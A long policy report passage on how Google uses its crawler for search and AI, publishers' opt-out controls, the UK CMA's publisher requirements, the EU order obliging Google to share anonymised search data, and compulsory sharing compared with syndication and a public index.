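Publishers say they have nothing to bargain with except the ability to block crawlers. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but a publisher can reasonably doubt that being cited will pay for its reporting. If it lets every crawler in for free, AI companies have no reason to pay for access. The New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawler and sued the company in 2023, then sold a licence to Amazon in 2025.

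That bargaining power is probably weak for training, where a developer can drop more than a thousand news sites with little effect. It is stronger for grounding, because old copies don't contain the latest news. But robots.txt works worst against live fetching, so a publisher that wants to be paid for it needs to block crawlers at the network level or go to court. A small AI company could more easily afford to pay per answer than to sign a $16 million licence, since its bill would grow only with its users. Publishers would have to accept small, uncertain payments from many buyers instead of a large payment from one.

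## Google's use of one crawler for both search and AI

A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing its visitors from Google, but blocking Googlebot removes its site from the search engine most people use. Google also uses the pages Googlebot collects in its AI products, and for years a site could not refuse that use and still participate fully in search. Google made the two uses easier to separate in 2026, partly because the UK's competition regulator required it.

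### From one visit to several products

When Googlebot fetches the Paris bicycle shop's page on slipping chains, Google can put the page in both its search index and Docjoins, the store that supplies Gemini's pre-training text. AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search, have no search crawler of their own. According to Google's guide for website owners, both use the company's core ranking systems to retrieve pages from the search index. A model also writes several related queries based on the user's question, a method called query fan-out. A question about a chain that slips on hills might lead to searches for worn sprockets and loose cables, and the shop's page could supply part of the answer.

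A page can appear in Google's AI search features only if Google is allowed to show an extract from it in ordinary results. Before 2026, an owner could therefore keep a page out of the AI features without leaving search by marking it "nosnippet". But the tag also removes the extract from the ordinary result, so the page would be listed without a description among competitors that have one.

In a 2023 statement quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google defended using one crawler for both search and AI by saying that AI is "built into Search, not bolted on". That describes the engineering fairly, since Google has long used language models to rank pages. But a ranking model sends a cyclist looking for advice to a bike shop's page, while an AI Overview can give her the shop's advice and leave her no reason to visit.

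### What Google-Extended lets a site refuse

Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023 as a name that site owners can list in robots.txt. According to Google's list of crawlers, the company's existing crawlers fetch the pages, and the name only controls how Google uses them afterwards. Cloudflare therefore has no separate crawler to block, and site owners have to trust Google to follow the rule once it has their pages.

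If a site disallows Google-Extended, Google will not use its pages to train future Gemini models for the Gemini app and Vertex AI, or to ground answers in those products. OpenAI lets a site refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but Google offers no such choice for the Gemini app. Publishers asked for one during the UK inquiry. Google objected that they would be free-riding by taking traffic from grounded answers while withholding the text needed to build the models.

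Google-Extended does not affect a site's ranking in Google Search or keep the site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. Since 2026, site owners have had another setting for those features.

| What the owner does | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Googlebot | Google can't read the page, though it may list the address | Google can't read new versions of the page | Google gets no new copies from Googlebot |
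| Adds "nosnippet" | Link without an extract | Text excluded | No effect |
| Disallows Google-Extended | No effect | No effect on whether the page appears | Refused |
| Uses the 2026 search setting | No effect | Text and links excluded | No effect |

### How much text publishers had withheld

Google's search division also used to be able to train Gemini on text that publishers had withheld through Google-Extended. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, testified on 2 May 2025 at the remedies hearing in the US search case that the opt-out covered only DeepMind's own training. A government lawyer asked whether the search division, once it had Gemini, could train it on the withheld text. Collins answered that this was correct, "for use in search", according to *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a Bloomberg report in Deccan Herald.

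The lawyer then produced an internal document from August 2024, which recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of its initial 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether opt-outs had really removed 50% of the tokens, and Collins said yes.

That share can't describe all of Gemini's training text, because 160 billion tokens would be about 4% of DCLM's training set, and frontier models use much more text than that. Fan and colleagues lost 8% of their tokens when they removed every page that sites had closed to AI crawlers. Google's document probably concerned a smaller collection with many news sites or other publishers that refuse training, although the report of the testimony doesn't identify the collection. The figure still shows that opt-outs can remove a large part of a collection a developer wants, and that Google's search division could have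 used text that DeepMind had to leave out.

The same document listed records of people's search sessions as another possible source of data. In a separate comment, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wondered how much a model would improve if Google trained it on search data, including rankings. Collins said he was not aware that Google had built such a model.

### What changed in 2026

Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the new setting, now tells site owners to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models that write answers in Search. This closes much of the gap Collins described. Google told the UK regulator that it could feasibly exclude withheld text when fine-tuning models that only generate those answers. But it also argued that it used answer-generating models for other search tasks, including ranking, and said it couldn't remove text it had already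 added to the models.

Google took longer to offer an opt-out from its AI search features. In January a Google executive told a House of Lords committee that publishers could opt out of training without a penalty in search, but did not comment when asked about AI Overviews, according to Tobitt's *Google IP boss* (2026). In February another executive called a clean opt-out from the AI features a huge engineering project. Google began testing one in the UK less than four months later, on 3 June, and made it available worldwide around the end of August, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026).

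The setting includes every site by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google removes its text and links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in its Discover news feed, usually within a few days. An owner can also register one folder of a site separately and exclude only that folder. The bicycle shop could withhold its repair guides and leave its opening hours available to AI Mode. Controls for single pages are due by 3 March 2027.

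If the guides are excluded, Google can still answer the question by summarising another shop's page, which may say much the same thing, and that shop gets the link. The setting is therefore most useful to a publisher whose material is hard to replace, or to many publishers that opt out together.

News sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may also unintentionally lose visibility in Top Stories. NewzDash, which sells visibility data to publishers, found that in 15.5% of US trending-news results with a Top Stories box, the box appeared inside an AI Overview. Its founder expects sites that opt out to disappear from those boxes. Google has not confirmed this, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026), and NewzDash did not publish its sample size.

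Owners at first had to decide without knowing how many visitors the AI features sent them, because Google reported only how often their pages appeared. On 1 December Google added clicks to the reports, along with groups of queries and each site's share of appearances (Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Owners can now compare the clicks they would give up with the clicks they get from ordinary results. They still can't see how many people would have clicked without the summary.

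### How much more Googlebot sees

In December 2025 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said at a WIRED event that Google saw 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI, 4.6 times as many as Microsoft, and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta. Cloudflare published lower figures the next month from a two-month sample of its own traffic. In that sample, Googlebot reached almost twice as many different pages as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about three times as many as Meta's crawler, somewhat more than three times as many as Bingbot, and 167 times as many as Perplexity's crawler.

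Cloudflare can observe this better than almost anyone because so much web traffic passes through it. But it also has a commercial interest, since its tools for blocking and charging crawlers are less useful when customers can't block Googlebot, the biggest crawler, without hurting themselves. Cloudflare used its figures to argue that regulators should make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers for search and AI.

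The ratios measure how much each company crawls, and blocking probably explains only a small part of the difference. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 96.0% of popular sites allowed Googlebot and 89.4% did not completely block GPTBot. If blocking were the only cause and every site were the same size, Googlebot would crawl about 7% more pages than GPTBot. The real effect is larger, because sites that block crawlers tend to have more text and robots.txt does not show network blocks. Even so, much of the gap must exist because Google's search engine needs obscure pages, while OpenAI needs far fewer of them to train a model.

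Google's advantage is also smaller in training than in search. Nearly as many of those sites disallowed Google-Extended as blocked GPTBot, so Google loses similar training material if it keeps its promise. Google faced no such restriction on grounding AI Overviews until this year, and sites must now find and change a setting to refuse.

### Whether Google still sends sites traffic

Google has responded to publishers by saying that its AI features bring people to the web. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the company says that people are more satisfied with Search and use it more often, and that it has added more links inside the answers. It reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. In August 2025 Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that total clicks from Search to websites were roughly stable compared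 with a year earlier, but she published no figures to support this.

There is now good evidence that the summaries themselves take clicks away from publishers. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8% and didn't change clicks on sponsored results. This is stronger evidence than the Pew data, which only compared searches with and without summaries, but the experiment didn't cover phones.

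Reid's claim could still be true. If a fifth of searches show a summary and each of those loses 39.8% of its clicks, total clicks would fall by about 8%, and a 9% rise in searches would make up for it. But the new searches need not lead to the same sites, so a publisher whose readers mostly ask factual questions could lose heavily while the total holds steady.

### The challenges in Britain, Europe and the United States

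The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company without first proving that Google broke the law. It imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026, and most of the duties took effect on 3 December. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning and grounding, both in Search and in products such as Gemini. Google may not demote a site in ordinary results for using these controls, and it must attribute content accurately and tell publishers how often people see and click on their links.

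The CMA prohibits Google from getting around a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. But it lets Google use open datasets, because these are available to anyone. Google could therefore still train on a newspaper's articles if the newspaper withholds them from Google but allows Common Crawl to crawl them.

The requirement doesn't oblige Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects that being able to refuse will help them negotiate, and says it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if needed. Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, a former Google engineer, argued in the consultation for compulsory licensing instead. They think publishers can't realistically leave features as prominent as AI Overviews. Google can easily replace one site's answer with another's, which supports their view, at least for ordinary information.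 An exclusive investigation is harder to replace, so a large newspaper may get more from the rule than the bicycle shop.

The European Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google abuses a dominant position by using publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment, and without letting them refuse that use and still appear in Search. It is also looking at YouTube, where Google can train on creators' videos but the site's rules forbid rival AI developers to do so. The case falls under ordinary competition law, is separate from the EU's order on search data, and has no deadline. It was still open in June 2026, when the CMA listed it among developments to watch. The new opt-out addresses part of the complaint, but not payment.

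In the United States, the government asked for a publisher opt-out as one of the remedies in the search case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in September 2025, finding that the proposal "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts", which involved its contracts to be the default search engine. The court also considered the proposal too regulatory. It did not decide whether using publishers' pages this way is itself illegal.

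Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, raised that question in the same court ten days later. It claims that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply text for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search results. Penske says that about 20% of Google searches linking to its sites show an AI Overview, and that by the end of 2024 its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. The fall could have other causes, and AI Overviews had been available in the United States only since May 2024. Google called the claims meritless and asked the court in early 2026 to dismiss them. An opt-out introduced in 2026 would not make up for losses Penske suffered before then.

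### What separate crawlers would change

Cloudflare and many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA judged that this would be about as effective as better controls but more expensive. According to a figure the CMA cites, Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler that repeated every visit would increase crawling traffic by up to half. However, an AI crawler could be more selective, and some publishers said the extra load on their servers would be small. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy. Microsoft also thought it disproportionate, but Bingbot serves more than one purpose too, so Microsoft could have faced the same demand.

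If Google used a separate crawler for AI, publishers could enforce a refusal to be crawled for that purpose. A site could have Cloudflare block the AI crawler, check its own logs to see which pages the crawler requested, or charge for each visit. But Google could still copy pages internally from search to AI, so a regulator would have to inspect its systems whether it used one crawler or two.

Rivals would benefit because Google's AI products would face the same blocks and prices as theirs, though rivals would not get any new pages. Most of the benefit would be in grounding, since Google-Extended already lets publishers opt out of training. A chatbot maker that pays for news could compete with AI Mode on more equal terms if Google had to pay as well. Google would keep its larger search index, its click records and the pages it has already collected.

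Google could afford the extra fetching. By the earlier rough estimate, one pass over 400 billion pages costs about $9 million if the crawler renders them all. Losing pages could be a bigger problem. If news outlets refused Google's AI crawler as often as they refuse GPTBot, about a third of them would be missing from AI Overviews. However, some would probably stay for the links, and Google could pay the ones it most wanted, as it already pays Reddit.

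## The European order to share search data

In 2025 the US court in the search case ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, as a remedy for breaking competition law. Google's duty to share search data in the European Union comes from legislation instead, and applies whether or not the company has broken any other law. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires the search engines it covers to give rivals, on request, data on what people searched for, which results they saw, where each result ranked and which ones they clicked. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the company must first anonymise any personal data. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* notes that Google is so far the only search company the EU has brought under the article.

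The duty took effect on 7 March 2024 but had almost no practical result for two years. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, adopted a binding decision on how Google must comply. Decisions of this type spell out an existing duty and carry no fine (European Commission, 2026).

### Google's first offer

Google launched a licensing programme for its search data the day before the duty took effect. Licensees got one file every three months. For each query, the file listed the results people saw, with their average position and the number of views and clicks. The figures were four and a half months old on average and gave location only by country. Only one company had taken a licence, for just a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which describes the Commission's reasoning in detail.

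Google's privacy rule removed most of the data a rival would want. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Google told the Commission that its thresholds removed 90–100% of unique queries and 30–40% of all searches. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026) puts the losses at more than 99% of unique queries and 42% of all searches. Truth on the Market's *Google Previews the Coming Tussle Between GDPR and DMA Article 6(11)* (2024) defended this kind of threshold on privacy grounds.

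The price was another obstacle. Google charged €1.50 to €9 per 1,000 unique queries, depending on the buyer's search revenue. A company with revenue of €50 million to €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for one full file, or €13 million for a year's worth. Neeva paid less than half that for the data it licensed to train its first models.

### Who can get the data

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the new terms for access to Google's search data. An applicant's search service must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the previous year. The company must also have offered search there for the last two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google may reject companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk.

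Read literally, these rules exclude an older company that has only recently added search. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and gave Claude web search in March 2025, so it might not qualify until March 2027 at the earliest.

Google wanted to exclude all chatbots, arguing that they are virtual assistants and can't handle searches for a particular website. The Commission replied that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. A chatbot that searches the web therefore qualifies if it meets the same tests as a search engine.

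PPC Land reports that the Commission also believes Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT and Claude at finding web content because of Google's search data. A US court's 2025 finding that Gemini had no distinct lead in factual accuracy casts doubt on this but doesn't disprove it, since a chatbot can retrieve better pages than its rivals and still make as many mistakes. The Commission needs stronger evidence for its claim than Google's larger store of data.

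A chatbot maker may use the data to improve how its product finds and ranks pages, including pages used for grounding, but it may not train its general-purpose language model on the data. If Turley was right that OpenAI can build its language models without click data, this ban does the company little harm. No recipient may use the data for advertising or consumer profiling, or to copy Google's results systematically.

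Recipients must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, a second within six months, and then one every year. They must also keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete them after 13 months. The cost of meeting these requirements is largely fixed, so it will burden a small search engine more than Microsoft or OpenAI.

### What Google must share, when and at what price

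The order requires Google to share the data it collects and uses to improve its search engine, but not its index or algorithms. Anything that could identify the searcher is removed first. For each search that remains, a rival will get the query as the user typed it and as Google corrected it, along with the language, region and type of device. It will also get the addresses on the results page, their positions, and a record of clicks, scrolling, hovering and returns to the page.

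The web addresses in the data may be as useful as the clicks. A rival can use them to find pages that Google's users see but its own index lacks, which should help with the obscure 20% of queries that are hardest for a new index to answer. The rival still has to crawl those pages itself, and some sites allow only the largest search engines to crawl them.

The order covers searches that lead to AI Overviews and the first query of each session in AI Mode. It does not yet cover Gemini. The Commission considers Gemini a way of reaching Google Search, but left the terms for its data to later talks. If people move from search engines to chatbots, this gap will grow.

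Google must deliver the data in daily batches, no sooner than seven days after each search. It may take longer only if it shows that a shorter delay isn't feasible. A rival would learn about a rise in searches for a recalled bicycle chain about a week later, rather than months later as with the old files. The delay still makes the data useless for breaking news. Each recipient can receive the data for up to five years.

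The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital Google needs for this. That return can't exceed Google's weighted average cost of capital, which is roughly what its investors and lenders expect to earn. Google wanted a price based on what the data are worth to buyers. Rivals answered that the data are a by-product of people using Google's search engine, so the company has already paid to collect them.

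Recipients split the common costs equally, so each pays less if more of them sign up. Google may charge a further margin to companies of gatekeeper size, which could include Microsoft, but not to small and medium-sized companies. Nobody outside Google can yet calculate the total charge. Google had to finalise the dataset by November 2026 and has until January 2027 to set its prices. Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026) reports that sharing must also start from January.

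### How the order anonymises a search

The Commission paid Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who once led Google's anonymisation consulting team, to help design the method. Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, describes five steps:

1. Google removes account names, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link one search to another by the same person. The day of the search remains.
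2. Software picks out names, street addresses, phone numbers and similar items, and splits the rest of the query into words. Google deletes the search unless more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have searched for each of these items and words within 13 months.
3. Google deletes queries that are longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language. In English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
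4. Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, language and type of device that day. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the search.
5. Google links up to three searches by the same person if each one refines the last, for instance when someone types "slipping chain" and then "slipping chain hub gear".

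The second step treats a full name as one item, so a search for a private person can fail the test even if millions of people share the first name and thousands share the surname.

The third step should matter little to chatbot makers, since their models usually search with short queries. For example, "Bicycle repair 11th arrondissement open Monday" has 46 characters, which would fit under the limit for English queries.

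Ads go through a further filter. According to PPC Land, Google removes the advertiser's address but still records that an ad appeared and how users responded to it, but Desfontaines writes that the method excludes all sponsored results. PPC Land's account is probably more reliable because it follows the text of the decision more closely.

### What a threshold does to rare queries

Suppose 1,000 signed-in people with slipping chains each search once. Of these, 640 type "slipping chain". The other 360 use 120 more specific wordings, such as "chain slips uphill after new cassette", with three people typing each one.

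Google's old rule kept a query only if at least 30 people had typed the same text, so it would keep only one of the 121 distinct queries, "slipping chain", which is the one a rival needs least. It would lose 99% of the distinct queries but only 36% of the searches, both within the ranges Google reported for its real data.

The new rule checks each word separately. Many people have used "chain", "slips", "uphill" and "cassette" in searches, so the rule keeps the longer query even though only three people typed it. If 18 of the 120 wordings contain a misspelling or part number that 50 or fewer people have used, the rule deletes those 18 wordings and keeps the other 102.

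| Rule | Distinct queries kept, out of 121 | Searches kept, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 people typed the whole query | 1 | 640 |
| More than 50 people used every word in it | 103 | 946 |

The example is invented, but the Commission's figures show a similar contrast. Its word rule removes 10–20% of unique queries, and doubling the threshold to 100 users would raise that share by less than ten percentage points. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less than the decision to count words instead of whole queries.

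The searches that disappear, such as those for a discontinued part by its number, are still valuable. Google also updates the list of permitted words only once a month, so searches for a newly launched product may be left out until Google adds its name. Small languages are at a disadvantage too, because Maltese searches on tablets, for example, might come from fewer than 1,000 signed-in users in a day.

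### Whether the method protects people

The first step addresses a failure from 2006, when AOL released search logs that replaced each user's name with a number. The number still linked each person's searches, and journalists identified one user from queries that included a surname, a local landscaper and a named housing development. Without that link, an attacker has to guess which searches came from the same person.

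Google says users would be too easy to identify from the shared data. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports that in spring 2026 Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist, told the Commission that a Google team had identified individual users in less than two hours from data processed under the draft method. That draft, from April, had weaker privacy protections than the final order. It required groups of only 50 users and used much smaller areas for location, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

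The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months and had picked out the worst cases. The Commission's two outside experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. In one test, a language model proposed 30,000 groups of searches, and the experts checked the five most sensitive. Many of the proposed groups were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another test, the chance of correctly matching searches on a similar topic was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000 queries. For unrelated topics, it was close to that of a random guess.

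Checking five groups out of 30,000 proves little. The second test is better evidence, because an attacker needs to combine unrelated searches to build a profile of someone. Google's exercise shows that the draft exposed some people, but not how many. Desfontaines accepts that a few searches may remain identifiable and relies on contracts and audits to cover that risk. Google objects that nobody could reliably detect a recipient who broke the contract. The order doesn't fully solve this problem, because an audit can check a company's systems but can't rule out a dishonest employee.

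Some critics of the April draft had no obvious reason to side with Google. TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying* quotes the independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who called the plan one of Europe's biggest risks this year. It also reports that Josep Pujol of Brave thought the plan failed to protect users from re-identification. Brave could apply for the data, which makes its criticism more credible, but it also has commercial reasons to object, since it markets its products on privacy and has an index that its competitors lack.

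Other responses are harder to judge. The Commission found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation, that at least 30 of them then gave their views, and that Google had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission is not neutral in this matter, but it based this account largely on Google's replies to formal questions.

### Whether it is lawful

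Lawyers disagree about whose data Google has to anonymise. The Commission says Google must anonymise the searcher's data. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide who searched but may leave Mbappé's name in the query. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still protects people named in queries, and each recipient becomes responsible for handling their data lawfully.

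Europe's data protection authorities have so far accepted much of this approach. In draft guidelines written with the Commission, the European Data Protection Board accepts that contracts can reduce the risk that remains after a company alters the data, and tells companies to choose the method that keeps the data most useful. The board discussed the search measures with the Commission four times in 2026 and sent written comments in May, but these consultations do not amount to approval of the final method.

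Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* doubts that the Digital Markets Act can have a lower standard of anonymisation than the GDPR. It welcomes the larger groups and the separate computing environment, but points out that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. The data policy think tank CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) supports the sharing duty but asks for one consistent standard, because the authorities are working on the same question in three places. Without one, a company that receives the data could follow the order and still face a complaint under the GDPR.

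### Whether the data will help rivals

ICLE (2026), a law and economics think tank, argued during the consultation that extra search data bring diminishing returns and that anonymisation lowers their value further by removing rare queries. It wanted the Commission to show that each data field would improve a rival's search results. The argument about diminishing returns is consistent with the studies of click data for common queries. The objection about rare queries was strong against Google's old file, but it is much weaker against a rule that keeps at least 80% of unique queries.

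*A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, by outside researchers in Tech Policy Press, had proposed a similar word rule and also suggested groups of 1,000 users. The order thus follows a design that some advocates of sharing considered safe and useful. No search engine has yet trained on the full dataset, so its effect on search results is unknown.

The order's effect depends largely on how Google carries it out. Wolters Kluwer observes that cost-based pricing gives Google little to gain from selling the data and good reason to delay or degrade them. It also questions why Google should judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant, which governments normally do with help from their intelligence services. DuckDuckGo is concerned that rivals must pass outside audits while Google reports its own costs and filtering figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external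 audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission may inspect Google's costs, and Google must tell recipients every quarter how much each filter removed. These checks are weaker than a regular independent audit, especially for the filters, because a badly tuned name detector could delete thousands of harmless searches.

### Google's court challenge

Google challenged the order, along with a second one about Android, at the EU's General Court in late September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google said the decisions would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization", in a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). It also objects that the data would be shared without users' knowledge or consent, according to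 Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

Challenging an EU decision in court does not suspend it, so Google also asked the court to put the order on hold, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A company seeking a suspension generally has to show a plausible case and serious harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Google has a reasonable argument on harm, because nobody can take back private searches once they leak. But recipients must pass an audit before they receive any data, and a long suspension would leave rivals with the old file, which almost none of them wanted. By early December, no ruling on the request had become public, and the January start date still applied.

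Google is also appealing the 2025 US judgment, which requires it to share data from its search index and on users' behaviour with rivals approved under the judgment. Truth on the Market's *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* favors the American approach because the court tied it to proven harm and capped what Google must share. It may matter more to a company building its own search engine that only the US judgment includes data from Google's index, while the European order offers a steady supply of recent searches.

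| | European order | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Queries, results seen, positions and clicks from European users, but no index | Data from the search index and on users' behaviour, but no advertising data |
| Frequency | Daily batches, at least seven days after each search, for up to five years per recipient | Capped instead of continuous, under a judgment that lasts six years |
| Recipients | Search engines and chatbots with web search that pass the eligibility tests and audits | Qualified competitors, meaning firms approved under the judgment |
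| Price | Google's extra cost plus a capped return, with a further margin possible for the largest buyers | Marginal cost |

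## Policy options compared

The European and US orders both make Google share click data, but its rivals lack other things too. A start-up without an index can do little with a record of which pages people chose, and a newspaper gains nothing from it. Governments could address these other needs by making Google supply its search results to other companies (known as syndication, which the US judgment already requires to some extent), paying for a public index, letting websites refuse AI use of their content without leaving search, or setting up a common licence for web content.

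| Measure | What is scarce | Who gains most | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory data sharing | Clicks on rare queries | Companies that already run an index | Recipients, through fees, and searchers, through some loss of privacy |
| Compulsory syndication | Good results for rare queries | Companies without a full index | Google, and independent sellers of search results that lose customers |
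| Publicly funded index | Pages that are already sorted and searchable | Universities, start-ups, services in small languages | Taxpayers |
| Separate permission for search and AI | A way to refuse AI use and stay in search | Publishers whose material is hard to replace | Google, and users who get thinner AI answers |
| Collective or statutory licensing | Affordable, lawful access to many owners' text | Small developers and small publishers | AI companies and their customers |

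### Compulsory sharing and the AT&T decree

Supporters of compulsory sharing often cite a 1956 consent decree, a settlement between the US government and AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network. The decree required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, including those on the transistor. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*, credit the decree with a 12% increase in innovation and think shared search data could help AI-powered search in a similar way.

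The evidence comes from patent citations. A new patent lists the earlier ones it builds on, so citations from other companies are a rough measure of follow-on innovation. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies and compared how citations to each group changed after the decree. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) shows that citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1956. Bell's patents then drew more citations than the matched patents for about five years, until around when they expired.

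The estimated effect differs between versions of the study. In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17% over five years, or around 1,000 extra citations, about one for every eight licensed patents. An earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, gives 7%. The 12% estimate falls between these, and all three are positive, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

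Where the increase occurred matters more for search. In the working paper, start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on innovation by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%. But there was no increase in telecommunications, although 42% of the patents were in that field. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to.

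A new search engine has a similar problem, because Google owns Chrome and Android and pays to be the default in Safari. In the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google's data brought Bing hardly any new users, which fits the telecommunications result. Chatbot makers are in a better position because they already have users. However, the decree also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, so the companies that benefited never had to compete with it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with Google.

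Compulsory licensing can work in the monopolist's own market. In 1975 Xerox settled a US antitrust case by agreeing to license more than 2,000 patents, and innovation in copiers then rose significantly, according to Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026). The consultancy attributes the rise to patents having been the main barrier to entering the copier market, whereas Bell's rivals faced other barriers too. Most of the new patents came from Japanese companies, which used the technology to make small, cheap desktop copiers. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) condemns the settlement for handing Xerox's know-how to foreign competitors, but ProMarket reports that American consumers benefited from the new copiers.

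Search data also differs from patents in several ways that make the AT&T result hard to transfer:

- A patent is already a public document, and the decree only removed Bell's right to charge for using it. Search logs are secret, so Google has to prepare and deliver them, and it can do this badly.
- Search logs can reveal people's illnesses and debts, and patents contain nothing of the kind.
- Bell gave up a fixed stock of inventions. Click records lose value as pages and interests change, so rivals need a continuing supply.
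- Free licensing can discourage future inventions. Google collects clicks as a by-product of running a search engine and would keep doing so.
- Inventors used Bell's patents to make new things. A search engine might use Google's clicks mainly to produce rankings more like Google's.

The transistor is a partial exception to the first difference, because other companies needed teaching as well as permission. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that licensing and the transfer of know-how did more to spread the transistor than the level of royalties did. For search data, clear documentation may therefore matter as well as price.

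### Selling results or building a public index

Syndication helps a company sooner than click data does, because the company can immediately show Google's results or feed them to its model. But it may never build anything of its own. Commercial experience with Bing is mixed. Neeva and Brave started with Bing's results and replaced most or all of them, while Ecosia and Qwant relied heavily on Bing for years before announcing a joint index.

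A low regulated price makes building less attractive. If an index costs *F* dollars a year and bought results cost *p* dollars per search, building one pays off above

*n* = *F* / (365 × *p*)

searches a day. The engineers that Neeva's founder thought necessary would cost $30 million to $45 million a year. At $5 per 1,000 searches, the break-even point is 16 to 25 million searches a day. At $1, it rises to between 82 and 123 million, which few companies will ever reach. The real thresholds are higher because *F* here leaves out crawling and the machines that answer queries. A cheap supply of Google's results would also take customers from Brave and Exa, which sell an alternative to them. Regulators can limit the damage by capping the share of queries a company may syndicate and lowering the cap each year.

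A public index would avoid dependence on Google, but it needs permanent funding. Under this report's earlier cost assumptions, fetching and rendering 40 billion pages once a month would cost about $11 million a year. Adding the cost of the same engineers brings the total to roughly $41 million to $56 million, excluding the cost of answering queries. That is a small sum for the European Union, but many times the budget of its Open Web Index pilot.

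A publicly funded search index would start without click data, so it would be weakest on ranking, and websites could refuse its crawler as they refuse others. Google could download the index too. The government paying for it may also be tempted to influence which pages it contains, so the body running it would need some independence. Common Crawl's wide use in training shows that developers will use a free collection of pages, but nobody has yet run a public search index at a scale that would test the idea.

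### Permission and payment for websites

Separate permission helps publishers bargain only if Google can't easily replace their pages. There is little evidence yet, since most of the UK's requirements have only just taken effect.

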